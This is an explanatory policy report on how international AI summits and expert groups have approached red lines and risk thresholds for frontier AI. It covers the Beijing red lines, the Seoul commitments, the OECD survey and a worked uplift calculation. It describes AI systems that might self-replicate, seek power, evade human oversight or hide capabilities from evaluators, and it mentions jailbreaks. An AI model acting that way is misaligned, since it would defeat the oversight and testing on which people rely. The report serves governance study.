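# AI red lines and risk thresholds at international summits, and what technical working groups can contribute

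## What red lines and thresholds are, and how a summit agenda is made

Since November 2023, heads of government, ministers, AI companies and researchers have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). They have repeatedly discussed what limits governments should jointly set on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems. The proposals take two forms. A red line prohibits a use or behaviour of AI outright. A threshold marks a level of risk, or of a proxy for risk, above which a developer must add safeguards or stop. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the European Union undertook to identify shared thresholds for severe risks.

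The summits are not based on a treaty, but *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, described them as the central venue for international work on AI governance. The next summit will be in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host in 2028, according to the Emirati magazine Al Jundi.

| Summit | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|
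| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul, Republic of Korea | 21–22 May 2024 |
| AI Action Summit | Paris, France | 10–11 February 2025 |
| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi, India | 16–20 February 2026 |
| Geneva AI Summit | Geneva, Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) |

### Red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that civil society groups launched in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Under that definition, a red line applies regardless of the activity's benefits or the quality of its safeguards.

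Nearly every proposal addresses AI help with biological weapons. A prohibition can apply to people, so that nobody may use an AI system to develop such a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, both of which the Seoul ministers cited, already cover most of this without mentioning AI. A prohibition can also apply to the AI system, which must never give such help, whoever asks. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes that a system must by design refuse all requests for help with biological weaponisation and never give an unauthorised user "detailed, actionable assistance".

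Red lines on use and on behaviour would be enforced differently. Governments would typically enforce limits on use after the fact, through penalties for violations (World Economic Forum, 2025). For behaviours, the OECD essay would require the developer to show before release that the system will stay within the line, much as the operator of a nuclear plant has to demonstrate a very low probability of failure before starting it up. The essay's answer to whether the developers of today's large language models could do this is "probably they cannot", because nobody can reliably trace why a model produces a given output, and users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals. A behavioural red line would therefore keep many current models off the market. The essay accepts this consequence and says that developers who cannot show their system is safe have to design something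 else.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon using the system's instructions. That figure would become a risk threshold if it were set as a maximum over a fixed period. The period matters because a weapon may take several years to develop, and a twelve-month window would miss it.

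Analysts have to estimate such a probability from models of how an attack might unfold and from expert judgement, because nobody can measure it directly. They need information from companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and from governments, which have intelligence on who might want a weapon and how vulnerable a society is. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again, and does not go ahead until the figure is low enough. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds ideal in theory but so far too unreliable to settle a decision alone. They recommend that companies use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

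A capability threshold is based on what a model can do rather than on the probability of harm. The Seoul ministers came close to setting one when they recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. To test for that, someone has to decide how much help counts as meaningful. One way is to measure uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model's help than without it. In a hypothetical test, volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon, some with the model and others with only the internet. The model reaches the threshold if its help raises the success rate from 5% to 15%.

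Developers run evaluations of this general kind, and governments can too, through the AI safety institutes that several have set up to test advanced models. A developer whose model reaches the threshold must have specified safeguards in place before it continues training or releases the model, and must pause if it has none. The test doesn't measure anything outside the model, such as how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get access, or how well prepared the public health system is, so two models with the same score can pose quite different risks.

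A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, without reference to weapons. The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶ and required developers to notify the government and report their safety test results.

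The main attraction of a compute threshold is that the developer can calculate training compute before there is a model to evaluate. But compute is a crude measure of danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, new architectures and more efficient algorithms all raise capability without more compute, and that it remains unclear how to count compute for some types of system. A small model trained on well-chosen biological data could stay under the limit and still give more dangerous help than a larger general model. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

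None of these definitions is universally accepted, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* notes. The paper reports on a meeting at the Paris summit where the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from AI companies, the nuclear industry and aviation. It notes that some people use "capability threshold" to mean the capability alone and treat safeguards as a separate response. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used "risk thresholds" for what Koessler and colleagues class as capability thresholds. Under the commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul, a threshold can be based on capabilities, risk estimates, the safeguards in place or the deployment context. Two delegations can therefore agree to "thresholds" and mean different things.

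### Prohibitions and conditions

Suppose a model gives expert-level help with dangerous pathogens, and its developer restricts it to vetted researchers, monitors every session and guards the model against theft. The developer may proceed under a capability threshold if these safeguards are good enough, but not under a red line against any system that facilitates the development of biological weapons.

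The Seoul ministers used a conditional definition, planning to identify thresholds at which the risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), a press release from the UK government, which co-hosted the summit with the Republic of Korea, also referred to thresholds for severe risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* instead described the same statement as a plan for red lines.

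Some of this blurring is justified, because a conditional limit works as a ban until somebody develops an adequate safeguard. For roughly this reason, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* counts company frameworks as red lines already in operation. It cites OpenAI's commitment to halt further development of models above a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

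Red lines also depend on thresholds. The campaign's example of a prohibition on systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction needs a measure of how much help counts, since even a chemistry textbook helps a little. That measure will closely resemble a capability threshold. The word "unauthorised" in the OECD essay allows access for vetted users, and vetting is a safeguard. The essay recommends fixing one boundary where a behaviour is definitely acceptable and another where it definitely is not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

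Vague wording probably also has a diplomatic use, because governments that want prohibitions and governments that want room for safeguards can both sign it. This is an inference from the texts. The companies' Seoul commitments put "intolerable" and "unless adequately mitigated" in the same sentence, so readers can emphasize whichever phrase supports their position.

### From theme to adopted text

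Whether any such limit reaches a summit text depends first on the host. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, found that the host sets the agenda and typically decides whom to invite. It also found that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. The United Kingdom invited 28 participants to its ministerial day at Bletchley Park. France expected more than 90 countries in Paris and added subjects such as the future of work and culture.

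Once the themes are settled, officials negotiate the texts over several months. The most senior are known as sherpas, the personal representatives of heads of state or government who prepare a summit for them. Politicians then adopt the texts, and leaders and ministers sometimes adopt separate ones. In Seoul, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on 21 May, and ministers of 27 countries and the EU signed their own statement the next day.

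The preparations for Geneva illustrate how long the stages of planning a summit can take. Switzerland's government announced on 25 June 2025 that it intended to host, and told two departments to start work with India, the previous host (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). In May 2026 the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) still described the format, date and scope as open, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. The government fixed the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", on 12 August 2026, and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its Delegate for the summit (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). That leaves a little over ten months to prepare the texts.

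The two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Neither mentions thresholds or red lines, though both could fit under the second. OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the framework as open enough to include new developments.

### Where expert work enters, and who does it

Before a host chooses its themes, experts can influence which subjects it takes up. The Swiss government invited ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, to help with early consultation. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) draws together a roundtable and 55 written submissions, 52 with substantive answers, and does not claim to be a representative survey. ICT4Peace submitted it on 13 April 2026, four months before the government set the theme.

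During drafting, a definition or test that an official can paste into the text is much more useful than a general plea for safety. Hosts make room for such contributions at official preparatory events. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* (2025) describes a closed-door meeting of Indian and international experts, held more than four months before the summit in India, that the country's technology ministry recognised as an official preparatory event. Switzerland plans a series of meetings and consultations called the "Road to Geneva".

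Some technical work, such as agreeing on how to evaluate a model, takes longer than one host's preparations and has to continue between summits. The Seoul ministers intended this when they aimed to develop proposals before Paris. *AI risk thresholds*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposed that the Paris participants ask a working group to write a guidance document defining terms such as evaluation, deception and containment. Velasco and colleagues recommended that ministers and technical experts meet between summits to track earlier promises and prepare input for the next one. In July 2026, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts still drove the agendas and the secretariat was still ad hoc, and it again argued for technical meetings. Under that arrangement, work that one summit commissions can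 easily lapse when the next host takes over.

The kind of body that does the work also matters. In a group of government experts, states appoint members to speak for them. The United Nations has used such groups on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. Because the members represent their states, what they agree can go into a ministerial text with little change, but they are slow to agree. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is the international network of AI safety institutes, which had members from nine countries and the EU when Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo. China was not among them, and the memo warns that relying heavily on the network could discourage countries outside it from taking part.

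Members of an independent scientific panel are responsible for the evidence and do not negotiate on anyone's behalf. A panel of this kind, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produced the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, whose interim edition the Seoul ministers welcomed as a shared evidence base. The United Nations now also has an Independent Scientific Panel on AI, and the Global Call suggests that it publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. Such a panel can report how much uplift a model gives and how uncertain that figure is, but it cannot commit a government to act on its findings.

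An informal expert dialogue has no mandate from any state, so its participants can agree on wording that their governments have not accepted and are free to ignore. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes one such meeting, the International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, where Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton were among the scientists who called for red lines in AI development.

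A technical working group could draw its members from any of these circles, but it differs from them in having a mandate to prepare definitions, measurements or options on which a political meeting then decides. Participants at the UK and OECD meeting in Paris described a threshold as an answer to the question of how safe is safe enough, and so as a value judgement, which a precise number can hide. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to make that judgement. A working group can tell ministers what a ceiling of 0.01% would require of developers and how well anyone could check compliance, but the ministers should decide whether the figure is 0.01% or 0.1%.

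## 2023 to May 2024: from Bletchley to the Seoul promise of shared thresholds

### The Bletchley Declaration

The United Kingdom convened the first summit to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI" (UK Government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a joint declaration that recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models (UK Government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). People might misuse a model on purpose, or developers might lose control of one that does not follow human intent. The countries were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation.

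The declaration does not name a capability that no model should have (a red line) or a level of risk at which a developer should stop (a threshold). Each government could classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and the countries expected their policies to differ for the same reason. They asked developers to test their systems and to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, but a developer could meet that request with a plan that set no limits.

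The countries at Bletchley agreed to build a common scientific understanding of the risks and to develop evaluation metrics and safety-testing tools as part of their national policies. Any threshold would need both that understanding and those metrics and tools. The United States and the United Kingdom also announced at Bletchley that they would create AI safety institutes, and a new panel of international experts was to write a two-part report on the state of the science, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

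### Five red lines from Beijing

Scientists proposed actual limits before governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers. The Safe AI Forum, which supports them, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first dialogue near Oxford on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. Participants called in general terms for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks.

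At the second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, they wrote down specific red lines. The organisers describe the meeting on their site, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and the policy archive AGORA holds a copy of the full text, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024). The scientists called their list non-exhaustive. It has five lines:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
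- Power seeking: a system must not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: a system must not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: a system must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
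- Deception: a system must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception restrict what a system is *able* to do, while the line on power seeking restricts only what a system does. Under a literal reading, a model that could mount a damaging cyberattack has crossed the line even if it refuses every request to do so. That is much stricter than a rule about behaviour, and it would also apply to a model that a company builds for defensive security work, because the skills overlap.

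Most of the lines also contain a word, such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently", that somebody would have to turn into a measurement. The scientists recognised this and asked for methods to make the lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. The line on deception matters for all such tests. An evaluator testing whether a model can replicate itself has to trust that the model isn't hiding the ability. If the model can hide it reliably, a good test result is very weak evidence that the ability is absent.

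The scientists wanted governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, so that governments could see the most advanced systems in their territory and stop the distribution of dangerous ones. National regulators would then adopt globally aligned requirements. Developers would have to use rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. The scientists also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

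Enforcement would work through trade. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that its domestic rules met the global standard. This would give governments a strong reason to regulate their own developers, but it would also require every government to let outsiders judge its laws. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the texts adopted in Seoul in May 2024 contain anything comparable.

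Twenty-four people signed, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. They included UK government officials, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Zhang Peng of the AI company Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance. As reported in the newsletter, the signatures did not commit either company to anything concrete. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers say the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but do not name them or report any undertaking. Some signatories were less ambitious in public than in the statement. For example, Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the meeting, argued later that month for spending at least 10 or 15% of research budgets on safety.

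Later dialogues started from the Beijing list but concentrated more on proof and verification. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed that developers show their national authorities that their systems would not cross lines such as those from Beijing, according to AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)*. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, dealt with AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. Participants called for stronger safeguards on frontier models and better protection of critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

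### What the ministers wrote in Seoul

Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, cited the Beijing lines at the ministers' session in Seoul and argued for an international consensus on red lines. He also wanted continuous testing in all the main centres of AI development, and response protocols that would apply once a model crossed a threshold. One example was mandatory human oversight until the developer had shown the model to be safe.

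The ministers' own statement, which the Australian government published in full, is more cautious. It addresses limits mainly in clauses 1.2 to 1.6 and in one paragraph near the end.

In clause 1.2 the ministers recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models in their own jurisdictions. That wording would exclude a model that a developer uses only in-house. The ministers also acknowledged a role in identifying thresholds, which they did not limit to available models. The thresholds were to cover design and development as well as deployment and use, so a model could in principle reach one before anyone outside the company had access to it.

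The clause does not settle whether a threshold applies to a model with or without its safeguards. The ministers defined a threshold as the point where the risk would be severe without appropriate safeguards, which suggests testing the model with them removed. But their criteria for assessing risk include the safeguards already in place, how well these resist attack, and where and how widely people use the model. Suppose a model can give a great deal of help with a pathogen but refuses nearly all dangerous requests. It is above the threshold if evaluators test it without safeguards, but may be below it if they test the product people use. The most sensible reading is probably that the model's capabilities without safeguards determine when safeguards become necessary, and the other criteria help to decide whether those safeguards are good enough. The ministers did not say so, and two governments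 could have set incompatible thresholds based on the same clause.

The first example of a severe risk in clause 1.3 is meaningful help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, including their means of delivery. The Beijing line covers much of the same risk by referring to the biological and chemical weapons conventions. The ministers were narrower, as they did not mention nuclear or radiological weapons, or help that a model might give to a state's own programme.

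The second example, in clause 1.4, is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The ministers said a model could do this by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating or adapting without explicit human approval. Capability and propensity need different tests. An evaluator can test capability by instructing the model to try, but testing propensity requires putting the model in a realistic situation without that instruction and seeing what it does. The ministers wanted more empirical data on models that act with a high degree of autonomy, but they also acknowledged the need to prevent misuse and misalignment in the meantime.

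The ministers' examples omit cyberattacks and power seeking, both of which are on the Beijing list. It is surprising that they left out cyberattacks, since most of the same governments had singled out cybersecurity at Bletchley six months before. The examples don't exclude other risks, but anyone working from this text would have had agreed wording on two kinds of risk and none on cyberattacks.

The ministers gave developers a "particular responsibility" for the safety of their systems in clause 1.5. In clause 1.6, they planned to share evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes and to collaborate on testing guidelines. The day before, leaders had said they aimed to develop an international network for AI safety science and suggested that its members might create evaluations jointly. Both texts therefore gave the institutes work on measurement but not on thresholds.

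The promise is in the third paragraph of the closing section, "Way forward". The ministers planned to collaborate with the private sector, civil society and academia on a set of thresholds and a definition of the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. The commitment is weak because it does not oblige anybody to adopt a threshold, or even to finish a draft.

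The UK government announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds", but the ministers themselves did not call the thresholds "shared". A common set is the natural reading because the ministers planned the work together, though their text does not rule out different thresholds in different countries.

### What the promise left out

Computer Weekly reported that the statement "lacked specificity", and this is most obvious in what it left open about how the work would be done. The ministers did not assign the proposals to any new or existing body. They did not choose a method, so the thresholds could have been probabilities of harm, test scores or amounts of compute. They set no budget or interim deadline, although the French summit was less than nine months away. Companies, civil society and academia were to take part, but nobody had decided who would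 write the first draft or who would have to approve it.

The ministers also left open what would happen when a model reached a threshold. A threshold only describes a danger unless it triggers a response, such as a government requiring safeguards, demanding an external evaluation or stopping the release.

Like the thresholds, the final version of the scientific report on advanced AI was due before the summit in France. But the report had a chair, a group of writers and an existing text, all of which the thresholds lacked.

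Some of the vagueness is easy to defend, because twenty-seven governments were writing about the subject for the first time and said themselves that the science needed to advance. Fixing a number in May 2024 would have been unwise, but saying who was responsible for the work would have required no new science. The UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, came closest to claiming that role when she said that her country would "continue to play the leading role" in these conversations, but her government left office later that year.

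### Who signed, and China's absence

The 27 countries that signed in Seoul were mostly the same ones that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Mexico and New Zealand were new. Brazil, China and Ireland had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign in Seoul, although the EU, to which Ireland belongs, did. The signatories included France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which are the hosts of every later summit held or announced so far. Signing gave each of them a reason to put thresholds back on the agenda.

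The UK government said that Chinese officials, academics, civil society and companies took part in the Seoul summit in person, and that China engaged in the discussions on AI safety. According to CSIS, China was invited only to the ministerial meeting, as at Bletchley. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China was present but "not part of the agreements".

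Neither the UK government nor MLex gave a reason. The nearest thing to an explanation came before the summit, when the newsletter AI Safety in China noted that Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had represented China at Bletchley, did not appear to have mentioned the Bletchley Declaration in a March 2024 speech on AI governance. The newsletter suggested that this might reflect a general preference in Chinese foreign policy for UN-led forums. That would fit China's behaviour in Seoul, but it is an outside interpretation of a different event. It is less likely that China was refusing in general to join Western governments in texts on AI safety, because it also co-sponsored a US-introduced General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March.

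### The companies' commitments

On 21 May, the day before the ministers signed, the two host governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the companies, which include large American developers such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from the Republic of Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the summit in France.

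Under the commitments, a company first assesses the risks of its model before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close the model is to them. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below that level. It then continues to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the thresholds. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

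This goes further than anything the ministers signed, because it states what happens at the threshold, including the possibility of stopping, and it covers development as well as release. But each company decides what risk is intolerable and judges whether its own model has reached that point. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One considers the risk intolerable only when a model lets a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and the other as soon as a model noticeably speeds up a trained biologist. Both could keep the commitment even if the second had to halt while the first carried on.

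The text limits this freedom somewhat. Companies should take input on their thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". They should explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But they may change their approach if they publish their reasons. They may also withhold commercially sensitive information from the public if disclosing it would do disproportionate harm, though they should still share it with trusted actors, including governments, as appropriate. The text sets no penalty for breaking a commitment.

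The scope also has a gap, because the companies defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model can drop out of this definition when newer models overtake it, even though its ability to help with a weapon has not changed. The countries at Bletchley had also included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. The companies' definition leaves these out, so it would not cover a specialised biology model, for example.

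Donelan said that, under the two texts, companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set thresholds at which risks become severe. On that account, companies would decide how much risk was acceptable. Some people close to the industry were uneasy about this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in Seoul that he had asked everyone he met what safety meant to them and had received a different answer each time, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*. He doubted that a consensus among companies alone would be correct. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Computer Weekly that international agreement on the red lines was "vital".

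Zhipu's position was particularly awkward. The Chinese company was supposed to seek input from its home government where appropriate and respect the international agreements that government had joined, but China was not a party to the ministers' plan for thresholds.

The timetable caused a similar problem for all 16 companies. Their thresholds were supposed to align with relevant international agreements, and the ministers' proposals might have become one. But the companies' frameworks and the proposals were due before the same summit, so no company could wait to see what governments considered severe. By March 2025, four more companies had joined the commitments and twelve developers had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but governments had not agreed on a threshold for those frameworks to align with.

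## June 2024 to February 2025: the work on thresholds before Paris, and why the summit adopted none

The Seoul ministers had not said who should draft their thresholds, so the work before Paris was left to whoever chose to do it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran the largest project, asking experts and the public how thresholds should work.

### What experts told the OECD

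The OECD opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024 and surveyed experts from mid-September to mid-October. Its call for comments, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, cited the Seoul promise as one of several reasons for the work. The organisers wanted the results to inform further research and help policymakers and industry, but they did not offer to draft the proposals that the ministers had promised.

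Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) reported the results of both exercises in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 268 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers from outside it to take the survey, and 166 of the 379 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them. The consultation had six open questions and 45 participants.

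Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how they are set (1.54). They opposed leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people (1.08), and wanted thresholds harmonised internationally (1.14).

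Respondents supported capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01) to a similar degree, but compute thresholds much less (0.28). Most consultation participants who discussed compute wanted to combine it with other measures. If a model crossed a red line, respondents wanted the company to pause development and deployment (1.27). If it exceeded a capability threshold, they wanted additional safeguards (1.23), and a pause if the company could not provide adequate ones (0.83).

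They were much less sure about risk thresholds. They agreed that thresholds should inform decisions about deployment (1.22), but their average score was exactly zero on whether an estimate above the threshold should automatically block a release. They worried that companies would downplay risks to stay under a limit (1.44) and that no reliable methods exist for estimating the risks (1.23). One consultation participant wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

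Respondents from the private sector were less keen than the others on companies notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50, against 1.33), and were roughly neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08, against 0.70). These differences are uncertain because only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative, and acknowledge that a survey about how to design thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

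The survey's main limitation for the Seoul promise is that none of its 13 questions covered where a threshold should lie. A delegation could learn that experts want verifiable, harmonised thresholds of several types, but not how much uplift they consider too much. The full results also came too late for the Paris summit, appearing six months after it, in August 2025. Researchers had presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group in November 2024, according to the meeting summary (OECD, 2025).

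### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Consultation participants recommended the June 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues more often than any other source. It describes a method for turning an acceptable level of risk into something evaluators can test. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures to require.

In this method, somebody first sets the risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the routes from an AI model's capabilities to harm. Finally, they use the risk model to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. Koessler and colleagues say that companies already do some of this modelling, but mostly ask whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, not how likely that is. This can make capability thresholds too strict,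 for example if hardly anyone who wants to cause the harm has access to the AI model.

As an illustration, suppose a government allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a mass-casualty attack. Ten groups attempt an attack each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the model. The model's safeguards fail for 1 group in 5, so on average two of the ten get its help.

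- Without the model, the total chance of an attack is 10 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10,000 a year.
- If the model multiplies a group's chance of success by *u*, each group that gets help adds (*u* − 1)/100,000, and two groups add 2(*u* − 1)/100,000.
- The limit of 1 in 10,000 is the same as 10/100,000, so 2(*u* − 1) can be at most 10, and *u* can be at most 6.

The capability threshold is therefore a sixfold uplift. If 100 groups try each year, twenty of them get help, so 20(*u* − 1) can be at most 10 and the tolerable uplift falls to 1.5-fold. In general, the tolerable uplift is 1 plus the limit divided by the product of the number of groups, the share for whom safeguards fail, and the unaided chance of success.

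| Groups per year | Unaided chance of success | Safeguards fail for | Tolerable uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 6-fold |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 1.5-fold |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 5 | 51-fold |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 3-fold |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | 21-fold |

The government's limit is the same in every row, but the threshold ranges from 1.5-fold to 51-fold. Public evidence doesn't establish the number of groups or their unaided chance of success to within a factor of ten, so two competent teams could start from the same limit and reach very different thresholds. A government could be cautious and use the most pessimistic plausible inputs, but how pessimistic to be is a political choice.

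The inputs also affect how hard the threshold is to test. If 5% of volunteers succeed at a laboratory task without the model, the standard sample-size formula implies that a study would need about 35 volunteers in each group to reliably detect a sixfold uplift, and almost 1,500 to detect a 1.5-fold uplift. An attack also takes several steps, so the uplift on one task may differ from the uplift on the whole attack. If a model triples the chance of success at each of two independent steps, it raises the overall chance ninefold.

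For simplicity, the example assumes that the model doesn't lead more groups to try. It also covers only one model, so five developers who each used their full allowance would together add 5 in 10,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company counts its competitors' models as part of the baseline risk, each can justify being reckless by pointing to the others.

They do recommend measuring the added risk in absolute terms, as the example does, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. With ten groups, the limit allows the model to double the total risk, but with 100 groups it allows only a 10% increase.

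Koessler and colleagues think the exercise is worth doing despite the uncertainty. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also lets regulators treat different dangers consistently, whereas separately set capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may allow very different amounts of risk. The main drawback is that a company can get under the limit by producing a low estimate. As one remedy, they suggest asking different assessors about separate stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

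### The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power are the usual examples of industries with numerical limits. The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure is based on accident records. According to European certification guidance, there had historically been about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in ten million per flight-hour for all such failures combined. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them.

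This number is partly a convention, because the assumption of a hundred failures was arbitrary. But the accident rate it was based on came from experience, and regulators can keep checking that rate as aircraft fly. The example above has no comparable rate to start from.

The UK nuclear industry uses two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. According to Koessler and colleagues, a risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The OECD's respondents supported the same arrangement for AI (0.90).

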